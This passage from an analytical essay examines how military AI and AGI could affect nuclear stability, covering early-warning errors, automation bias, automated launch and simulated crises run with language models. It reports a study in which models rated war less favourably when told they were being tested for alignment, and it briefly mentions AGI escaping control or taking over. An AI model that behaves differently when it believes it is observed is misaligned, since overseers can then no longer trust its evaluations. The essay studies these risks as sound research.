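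The strategy also has a classified annex, and one of its published projects would develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The secretary of war listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should remove, and told them to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Horowitz, by contrast, is somewhat reassured by the strict testing that modern armed forces require. The strategy is not specifically about nuclear systems, and officials can waive only requirements not set by law. Still, analysts can no longer assume that American testing will be strict.

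Forecasts in studies of near-term AI also go out of date. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected an algorithm to be able to do mathematical research independently in about 45 years, with answers ranging from about 15 years to almost 85. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, about 15 years before the earlier survey's average date for mathematical research alone. Horowitz uses the 2017 survey mainly to show that experts disagree, so his argument still holds, but readers should not rely on that survey's numbers.

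A secret classifier is still less mysterious than a superintelligence. Its engineers know what data they used to train it, and an official with the right clearance can ask them. A rival might also learn its weaknesses from a spy or a leak. No one has comparable facts about a superintelligence, because none exists. The third premise is therefore fairly strong for government analysts studying a classifier with a fixed task. It is weaker for academics, and for general language models, whose answers even their developers struggle to explain, as Lonergan notes.

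### Whether AGI takes attention from present risks

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give a reason to worry about existing AI. They define an existential risk factor as something that makes a catastrophe more likely, or people less able to respond to one, without being the catastrophe itself. A war between great powers is the usual example. They suggest that competition over AI could become such a factor by discouraging international cooperation and safety precautions, and by raising the chance of armed conflict. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not estimate the size of the effect. They accept that some risks from AGI deserve attention, and want researchers to consider present AI too.

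The claim that AGI takes attention away from such risks needs separate evidence, and most writers who make it offer none. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that autonomous weapons have received less attention than superintelligence, but they do not measure the attention given to either. Lindsay says that hype about AGI tends to obscure the practical problems of military automation. Khlaaf (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, makes a similar complaint about a different distraction, saying that a preoccupation with AI that helps people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons has hidden the present use of AI for surveillance and targeting.

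In 2024, Black, Eken and colleagues examined the wider debate for the British government in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*. In four weeks they interviewed more than 50 people and reviewed about 200 sources. They found that much of the discussion concentrated on "killer robots" and threats to human survival, and warned that this might distract from less dramatic uses of AI in procurement, logistics and personnel management. Killer robots are a near-term subject, so by this reasoning a study of existing weapons can also be a distraction. Black and colleagues also listed the prospect of AGI among their priority risks. They called the choice between existential and nearer-term risks a "false dichotomy" and thought that major governments and technology companies could address both.

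Rendall and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that scholars of international relations have concentrated "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI, though their paper does not give a count either. Both complaints could be correct if they describe different groups. Machine-learning researchers may hear a lot about superintelligence, while deterrence specialists hear mostly about drones and early warning.

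*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether news about AI's existential risks makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. The paper reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to human survival, others read headlines about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about survival made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which people rated as more likely than existential ones throughout.

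One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about threats to survival rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for testing many hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. These results weaken the general claim that fear of one AI risk drives out fear of another. They are less informative about defence analysts, because a person can worry about two risks at once more easily than a research institute can fund work on both from a limited budget.

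Tracking money and working hours would better test whether AGI has drawn resources away from research on near-term military AI. The RAND initiative that helped commission Fearon's paper receives gifts from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. AGI has diverted their money if they would otherwise have funded research on early-warning classifiers, but not if they would have funded something unrelated or if their interest in AGI led them to fund military AI in the first place. Horowitz, who helped edit the resulting collection, has also kept writing about near-term systems.

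## What studies of near-term systems find and leave out

Research on near-term military AI has focused on a few ways a specific system might push nuclear rivals towards war, such as false alarms, faster conventional fighting and machines with launch authority. Researchers have also begun to test what language models recommend in a simulated crisis. The evidence for these dangers is uneven, and in most cases the same technology could plausibly make war less likely.

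### False alarms

On 26 September 1983 Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the incident had nothing to do with machine learning. But an armed force that trusted a new classifier completely might remove the officers who could overrule it.

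Arithmetic also supported Petrov's judgment that the alarm was false. Suppose that in a given period the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of periods without one. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Over ten million periods there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real, even though the system would be right in 99.9 per cent of all periods.

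The table varies the false-alarm rate and the chance of attack, with detection fixed at 99 per cent. These figures are illustrative as well.

| Chance of attack in the period | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | About 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | About 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | About 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | About 50% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of 10 raises the chance that an alarm is true to only about 9 per cent, and raising it to 50 per cent requires cutting them by a factor of 100. Better detection hardly raises that chance, because the system already detects nearly every attack.

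The last row represents a crisis, in which an officer may reasonably think an attack is a hundred times more likely than usual and should therefore take the same alarm much more seriously. But his estimate of the danger may be wrong, and software can make the error worse. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for assessing the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise.

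A second sensor can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If one with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the chance of a real attack in an ordinary period would rise from about 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. But two classifiers trained on the same simulated attacks could easily make the same mistake, and then the second alarm would add little.

Better warning software could also calm a crisis by giving leaders more time and fewer false alarms to react to. But this benefit could be lost if the improvement made officers more likely to believe the false alarms that remained. If officers believed one false alarm in 1,000 under the old system, the 10,000 false alarms in the example would produce ten mistaken reactions. If the better system cut the number of false alarms to 1,000 but led officers to believe one in 50, there would be twenty mistaken reactions.

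### How far people trust the machine

Some evidence suggests that people do relax in this way. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In an experiment that Horowitz cites, people who monitored a system unaided did better than people with a very reliable but imperfect aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its recommendations even when completely reliable indicators contradicted them.

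Military crews have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system's tracking and identification software contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units involved normally relied on the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

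Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested who is most prone to these errors by surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this levelled off among the most experienced.

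Kahn and colleagues gave the same exercise to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They found the cadets less prone to bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Military education may be the reason, though the researchers say they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The members of the public had taken part at least 22 months earlier, when AI tools were less familiar, so some of the difference may not be due to West Point.

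Horowitz and Kahn chose an aircraft-identification task partly because it resembles a junior operator's work. Their results are much weaker evidence of how a president would respond to hearing third-hand, with minutes to decide, that a computer has detected missiles.

### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz expects the danger to change in three stages as armed forces gain experience with AI. In the first stage, people expect more of the technology than it can deliver, and automation bias is at its worst. He thinks AI is most likely to damage stability during this stage, because a government may rely too heavily on a warning classifier, or overrate its own surveillance and take chances in a crisis.

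Disappointment then leads people to distrust the technology and underrate it, even as it keeps improving. Leading Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. A military at this stage might refuse to use software that would have exposed a false warning. In the last stage, calibration, experience brings trust into line with performance.

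Horowitz presents the model as notional and allows for exceptions. An accident could turn users against a technology they had started to adopt, and slightly too much distrust of a good warning system might be a useful safeguard. The survey he ran with Kahn supports the model less than it might seem to, because it compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as they learned. The order also differed from the model's, with wariness among the least experienced people and overconfidence among those who knew slightly more.

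Calibration also requires feedback, which is scarce in nuclear warning. Watch officers can learn how often a system raises false alarms, but without real attacks they cannot learn how often it would miss one. The Pentagon's goal of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release would make calibration harder, because staff would have to keep learning how far to trust a different model.

### Faster conventional war

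AI could put pressure on nuclear decisions without being connected to a nuclear weapon. Horowitz worries that a government might expect to lose a conventional war before it could make a reasoned decision about its nuclear forces, and so loosen its control over them in advance. People under time pressure also rely more on quick, intuitive judgement.

There is good evidence that AI is making conventional targeting faster. The American Maven Smart System uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 it let 20 people perform about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. In the American and Israeli war against Iran, it reportedly got information to senior commanders within minutes, which used to take hours or days. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war could not show how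 a nuclear-armed government would react to attacks at that speed.

On the other side, Horowitz observes that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeats that would leave them little time, so a faster defeat need not undermine deterrence. He makes an exception for countries whose conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on one could then endanger the other. The United States may be moving toward such shared systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking its forces and using AI to process their data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). An enemy that attacked the shared network to slow American bombing might inadvertently damage the president's link to the missiles as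 well.

### Machines with launch authority

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such promises usually mean keeping a human "in the loop" for the final decision. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* warns that this does not address other dangerous links between AI and nuclear command. According to Futurism, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

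A government might still want an automated system so that retaliation would follow even if an attack killed its leaders. This could be stabilising, since an enemy would gain less by killing them. A government might also want one to make its threats more believable, because a leader who keeps control of the weapons may lose his nerve, while a computer will do what it was programmed to do. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

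The British survey experiments used a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. All participants first read a vague version of the warning. Members of the public then read one of two explicit nuclear threats, one in which Putin would decide whether to launch and one in which AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Participating members of parliament read both threats in random order.

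In a September 2023 experiment with 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat by about 12 percentage points. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying an automated threat, compared with 11 per cent when Putin kept control. Schwartz and Horowitz then repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people, without the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

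The 117 members of parliament showed the opposite pattern. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent with or without automation, but were slightly less willing to defy the automated threat, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that some members may have been less sure of their estimates when the threat was automated, and preferred not to take the risk.

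This is fairly weak evidence that automation would work as blackmail, because the effect appeared in a different measure in each group. The scenario also removed a practical obstacle by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. In reality, a government would have to convince its enemy that it had switched on the software and would not quietly switch it off again. The public in the 2023 study thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, by about 13 percentage points, while the members of parliament saw no significant difference.

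### Which governments would take the risk

Horowitz hypothesizes that the more confident a government is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces. A government that can already retaliate has little reason to accept a less reliable system for the sake of speed or endurance. He points to the reluctance of American officials such as Robin Rand, who said in 2016, when he headed the US Air Force's nuclear and bomber command, that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, especially for nuclear missions. Russia, by contrast, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. Horowitz expects states that feel highly vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, to find automation more tempting.

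Russia, however, is an awkward example because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, and Horowitz attributes its interest in uncrewed weapons to its conventional weakness compared with the United States. He also suggests that autocrats may favour automation because they distrust their own officers, an explanation that would fit Russia and North Korea equally well.

A proper test would have to rate how confident each government was in its ability to retaliate before it made its choices about AI, because a state may build something like the Soviet Perimeter system to become more confident. The test would also need cases where the two explanations predict different things. For example, a democracy that doubted its ability to retaliate should be tempted by automation if Horowitz's hypothesis is right, but not if distrust of officers is what leads states to automate.

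China could provide a test over time of whether leaders become less interested in automating nuclear warning and launch as they grow more confident. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) expect China's arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. If the larger arsenal makes Chinese leaders more confident, their interest in automation should decline, all else being equal. If they grow more confident but automate more, that would count against the hypothesis. Secrecy will make either outcome hard to observe.

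### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most rarely took violent or nuclear action, but did so in some cases. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

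Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one for each model against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

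At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. Claude reached or passed tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule had pushed an already extreme choice higher. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne notes that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the story, because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios.

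Payne also concludes that conflict accelerated when each side found the other credible, but his evidence is thin. It comes from the three games in which a model played a copy of itself. The copies of Claude and the copies of GPT-5.2 both found each other credible, but the Claude game ended in seven turns and the GPT-5.2 game lasted 40. The copies of Gemini distrusted each other and were the quickest to go nuclear.

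Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, obtained much calmer results. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team asked eight models to choose a course of action for a named country. Running each prompt five times produced about 380,000 answers. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Models recommended threats or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect real doctrine.

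GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies and in a third. The third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), gave nine models the last move in a strategy game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention deaths or morality.

| Study | Task | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five actions in a single question | Nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |
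| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis lasting many turns | Tactical nuclear level or higher in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Choose the last move, where launching wins | Launched in 100% of runs in English |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, since a long game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons in about 27 per cent of games of that length. Game length explains only part of the gap, and much of the rest probably comes from how the researchers set up the task. Payne's games all ended with a winner, and Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win.

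Small changes in a prompt can greatly affect how often a model launches. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the English rate from 40 to 93 per cent. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the differences are too large to be chance. Some models were not sensitive in this way because they launched nearly every time in any language.

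In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. All 20 gave lower ratings, and the average fell from about 21 to 7, when he added one sentence telling the model that it was "tested for alignment with human values". The likelihood of winning was the most influential factor for 17 models without the sentence, but for only eight with it. An armed force that tells a model it is being tested for safety may therefore underestimate the model's willingness to start a war in actual use.

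Language models could also have a restraining influence. When Jensen and colleagues let them reject the listed options in a sample of scenarios, the models made 40 alternative proposals, only one of which had a nuclear element. Many of the proposals attached conditions or combined diplomacy with pressure. Such advice might help a sleep-deprived commander, but none of these experiments included commanders.

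### From simulated leaders to real commanders

Payne's results describe models that made the decisions themselves. To show that a model used as an adviser would make war more likely, researchers would also need evidence that commanders would consult it, describe the crisis to it much as the study did, and act on its answer. Research on automation bias examines whether people act on a machine's answer, but mostly for simpler tasks such as identifying an aircraft.

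It is also unclear how the models compare with people. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive, but that game had no nuclear options. People can be aggressive in games too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which officers, officials and academics had a cyber weapon that worked against the opponent's NC3. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of these groups launched a nuclear attack. The rules differed too much for a direct comparison with Payne's models, but a high rate of nuclear use in a game does not by itself show that a model is more reckless than the people it would advise.

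The simulations are more informative about reliability. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use on some runs and something milder on others. An officer who asked once would not know whether asking again would produce different advice, which is a good reason not to rely on a single answer, regardless of how commanders behave. A finished military system with its own instructions and documents might be more or less consistent, and would need its own tests.

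A more direct experiment would put officers through a crisis exercise, give a randomly chosen half of them a model's advice, and compare their decisions. The researchers could include some deliberately bad advice to see how often officers followed it. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of how people and models work together, and this experiment would connect research on models with research on automation bias.

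### What the approach leaves out

Studies of near-term AI usually examine one system and assume that nothing else in the world changes, so they leave out some potentially important effects.

One omission from most of these studies is the use of AI to invent weapons. They examine how software would change the use of missiles, submarines and aircraft that armed forces already have or are developing. Horowitz doubts that undersea sensors will soon expose submarines, partly because batteries and electronics would also have to improve. He accepts that faster progress would increase the danger, but he treats those improvements as separate from AI, which they would not be if AI did much of the engineering.

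The approach is also of little help in analysing a rapid shift in the balance of power. Horowitz's hypothesis starts from a government's existing confidence in its second strike, and he assumes in his three stages that armed forces will have time to learn. A rival whose AI improved very quickly might destroy that confidence while its opponents were still in the stage of overconfidence or distrust. Some of Payne's scenarios involved a rising and a declining power, but he wrote the shift into the prompt and told the models that the opportunity might not return.

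Systems that look safe separately may be dangerous together. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, before prices recovered. Horowitz cites normal accident theory, which holds that complex and tightly connected systems are prone to accidents, but he does not work through a particular combination of military systems. The Soviet Union had such a combination in 1983, when it used both VRYAN, a biased program for estimating the risk of attack, and a faulty system for detecting an attack. If Petrov had reported the detection system's false alarm as real, his superiors might have checked his report against VRYAN's estimates and found that the two agreed.

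## The argument for including AGI in the analysis

Studies of near-term military AI mostly leave out the use of AI to invent weapons and the possibility of a rapid shift in the balance of power. Both omissions are reasons to study AGI as well, and there are three more. Nuclear forces ordered today will still be in service when AI is very different, an unlikely but enormous change may matter more than a likely small one, and governments have begun to plan for AGI whether or not they have good analysis to use. These reasons are independent of one another.

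### Forces that will outlast today's AI

The US Navy designed its Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles, to serve for 42 years. It ordered the first in November 2020, a few months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, and plans to send it on patrol around 2030. That boat should retire in about 2070, and the last of the class in the 2080s.

AI changes much faster. METR's time horizons are currently doubling about every 3.6 months. Nobody should project that rate over a 42-year service life, which would contain 140 doublings. But if the trend lasted only two more years and then stopped, the best horizon would still grow about a hundredfold, from 27 hours to roughly 2,700, which is more than most people work in a year. The first Columbia would not yet have gone on patrol. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically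 valuable computer-based tasks by 2027.

So anyone judging whether these submarines will remain a secure second strike has to consider AI that does not exist yet, though it need not be AGI. Time horizons mostly measure software work, whereas a submarine is in danger only if somebody can find and hit it. A sensor network using narrow AI might make that possible before AGI arrives, or the physics of seawater might prevent it even with AGI. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd of RAND call the threshold to AGI unknown and perhaps unknowable, and expect advanced AI to transform armed forces whether or not a company crosses it soon. If they are right, a navy should plan for a range of AI abilities and worry less about when AGI will arrive.

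Armed forces can also adapt old weapons. The B-52 bomber entered service in 1955 to drop bombs on the Soviet Union from high altitude. When Soviet air defences improved, the US Air Force switched to flying it low, and later armed it with cruise missiles that could be launched from a distance. It intends to keep the aircraft flying into the 2050s. But the air force had years to make each change. If AI cut the development of a new sensor to months, a navy that takes most of a decade to build a submarine would have to depend on quicker remedies such as decoys, new patrol routes and new software. This possibility is a good reason to leave spare space and power in the submarine's design, and to keep more than one way of delivering a warhead. It is not relevant to a crisis next month, when only existing AI would matter.

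### AI as a producer of weapons

A general system might change the military balance more through what it invents than through what it does in battle. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". A state that had it first could make several breakthroughs in quick succession and surprise its rivals with the resulting "superweapons".

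They distinguish two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals while nuclear deterrence stayed in place, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could escape nuclear retaliation altogether, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher, or by building a missile defence that stopped any missiles that survived its first strike.

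An analyst can turn most of these examples into specified systems and ask how much ocean the sensors would have to cover, or how many decoys the interceptors could handle. The list also includes "unknown unknowns", which nobody can test, and an argument that relied on them would be open to Fearon's Calvinball objection. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the sole owner of a superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but Cortés also had many thousands of Indigenous allies, and a smallpox epidemic weakened the Aztecs.

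Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose a race for AGI but accept part of this reasoning. Armed forces could use general AI directly, for example in intelligence work, or benefit indirectly if it sped up science and therefore progress in narrow military AI. A general model might write the simulated attacks that engineers use to train an early-warning classifier, then search for false signals that fool it. The classifier that watch officers received would still be narrow. A study of use cases could describe it well once it existed, but would have trouble predicting how soon it would arrive or how quickly a rival could respond to it.

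They are less sure that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. An AI at what they call capability level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but have little advantage over one at level 29. Rivals could also close the gap by stealing the leading model, and no AI company can yet reliably stop a determined state from doing so.

### Mitre and Predd's five problems

AGI could change more than weapons. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave a US Senate subcommittee five reasons for concern, drawn from a paper he wrote with Predd. For each problem, the table adds a plausible link to nuclear stability that Mitre did not spell out.

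| Problem | What might happen | Link to nuclear stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One side suddenly gains a decisive weapon | Strong if the weapon threatens nuclear forces or NC3 |
| Systemic shifts | Widespread use of AGI favours finders over hiders, or mass over precision, or the reverse | Strong, since missiles could become easier or harder to find |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI teaches untrained people to make dangerous weapons | Indirect, for example if a government blames a rival for a terrorist attack |
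| Artificial entities | An AGI acts outside human control | A rival may take its actions for deliberate policy |
| Instability | The race for AGI raises tensions and leads governments to misjudge each other | Strong, and possible before AGI exists |

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike" that prevents the victim from retaliating in kind. This would leave the victim's nuclear missiles intact, so it is a subnuclear weapon as *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term. He also asked the senators what the government would do if an AI lab announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of people. METR's results on coding tasks make that seem less remote, though the people in METR's comparison were not necessarily in the top 1 per cent.

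In remarks summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one problem may worsen another. For example, a government that made its AGI research secret to keep it from terrorists might alarm a rival that could no longer see how far the research had advanced.

### Weisiger's limits on what AGI could achieve in war

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) supposes that someone builds AGI and asks what an army could do with it. He expects real advantages but thinks they are easy to exaggerate.

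Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. If a defender hides a missile in one of ten shelters, chosen at random, an attacker who can hit only one shelter will destroy the missile one time in ten, however intelligent he is. Weisiger makes the same point about the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had recognised the deception sooner, they could have cut off the German army. An AGI might have identified the best gamble available, but it could still have failed. A new military AGI would probably also have blind spots that an enemy could discover.

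Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple netting. Enemies focus on countering weapons that work well, so those weapons do not last long, and an army that relied on AGI would need a constant supply of new weapons. The number of drones in the field is roughly the number built each day multiplied by the days each survives. A factory that makes 500 a day keeps 5,000 in the field if each lasts ten days, but only 1,000 if countermeasures reduce that to two.

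Even a decisive victory might not bring the political result the winner wanted. Weisiger observes that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military power. AGI could make occupation even harder, because people might resist more stubbornly if they suspected that a friendly message was machine-made propaganda.

He concedes most on cyber operations, where he thinks AGI could plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. But he doubts that this would leave an enemy defenceless. Cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, although Russia had strong reason to try in Ukraine, and he sees no reliable way for an AGI to get past an air gap. It can be done, since the Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, reached isolated computers at an Iranian uranium plant. One such success would be enough to blind a single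 radar, but an attacker hoping to disarm a nuclear power would have to succeed almost everywhere at once.

Several of these limits weaken if AI also speeds up production. Weapons would be less scarce, although factories would still need raw materials, machine tools and electricity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that slow progress in robotics may hold back manufacturing, at least in the short term. Defenders would find it harder to adapt, because netting and jammers help only if they arrive before the next model of drone. If both sides had the same AI, this cycle would speed up without necessarily favouring either. Hiding missiles at random among shelters would also protect them less, since an attacker with enough weapons to hit every shelter doesn't need to guess which one holds the missile.

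Faster production would do little to solve the political problem of ruling conquered territory. But a government that fears for its nuclear forces may want to strike first even if it believes that an attacker would find its territory very hard to rule.

Weisiger considers a disarming nuclear strike almost impossible to imagine as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. AI-designed sensors and interceptors are supposed to change both conditions. He and Hendrycks therefore disagree more about what technology will be possible than about how deterrence works.

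### When a small chance is worth studying

An analyst who considers AGI unlikely may still study it because of its expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. The figures below are invented, and losses are in arbitrary units.

| | Accident with existing AI | Upheaval caused by AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 1% |
| Loss | 100 | 10,000 |
| Expected loss | 10 | 100 |
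| Share of the risk that a study would remove | One tenth | One hundredth |
| Expected benefit of the study | 1 | 1 |

AGI is ten times as great a worry in this example, yet the two studies are equally useful. If the study of AGI led to no action that reduced the danger, it would be worth nothing by this measure, however large the loss. The argument is therefore sound only if the analyst can say what the study would help somebody do. The analyst also needs evidence for the probability that doesn't come from the size of the loss, and has to count any harm the action might cause.

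Evidence for the probability is mostly opinion. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reports a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the US Defense Department. They are informed and take the danger seriously, but they have no record of past AGIs from which to estimate a frequency. Their estimates are also for losing control of AI, which is not the same event as a nuclear war.

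Small risks can also add up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophes that might each kill 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- an AGI with the wrong goals takes over
- people who control an AGI misuse it
- a state starts a preventive war to stop a rival's AGI
- repeated disruptions cause society to collapse
- people gradually hand power to machines

If each of the five had an independent 2 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10 per cent. They think the five rest on largely different assumptions, but accept that something that makes one less likely may make another more likely. For instance, an AGI that reliably obeys its owners is less likely to take over but may be easier to misuse.

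The method fails when the loss is infinite. A study that cuts the risk by half and one that cuts it by a billionth then both have infinite value, so the analyst cannot choose between them. The analyst also cannot advise a government on whether to race, because a rival's AGI might enslave the country forever, and the country's own AGI, if rushed, might escape control and do the same.

If the losses are finite, the question has an answer, though people may dispute it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a country a payoff of 0 if only its rival races for AGI, and 1 if both race. They first set the payoff for both racing at 2, following the advocates of racing, then lowered it to allow for catastrophes. Even at the lower value, a country sure that its rival will race does better by racing too. They add that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which could push the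 payoff for both racing below 0 and make restraint better. They also argue that a country's own choice affects whether its rival races.

### Governments that already plan for AGI

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual US defence act, requires the Pentagon to set up a senior committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Its members must write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". They must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and propose defences against its use. Their report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the committee expires at the end of that year. An earlier Senate bill (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have called it the Artificial General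 Intelligence Steering Committee. The final act uses the term AGI repeatedly but does not define it.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had established the committee or that it had met, though the Pentagon does not have to announce either. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Depending on when it started, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due.

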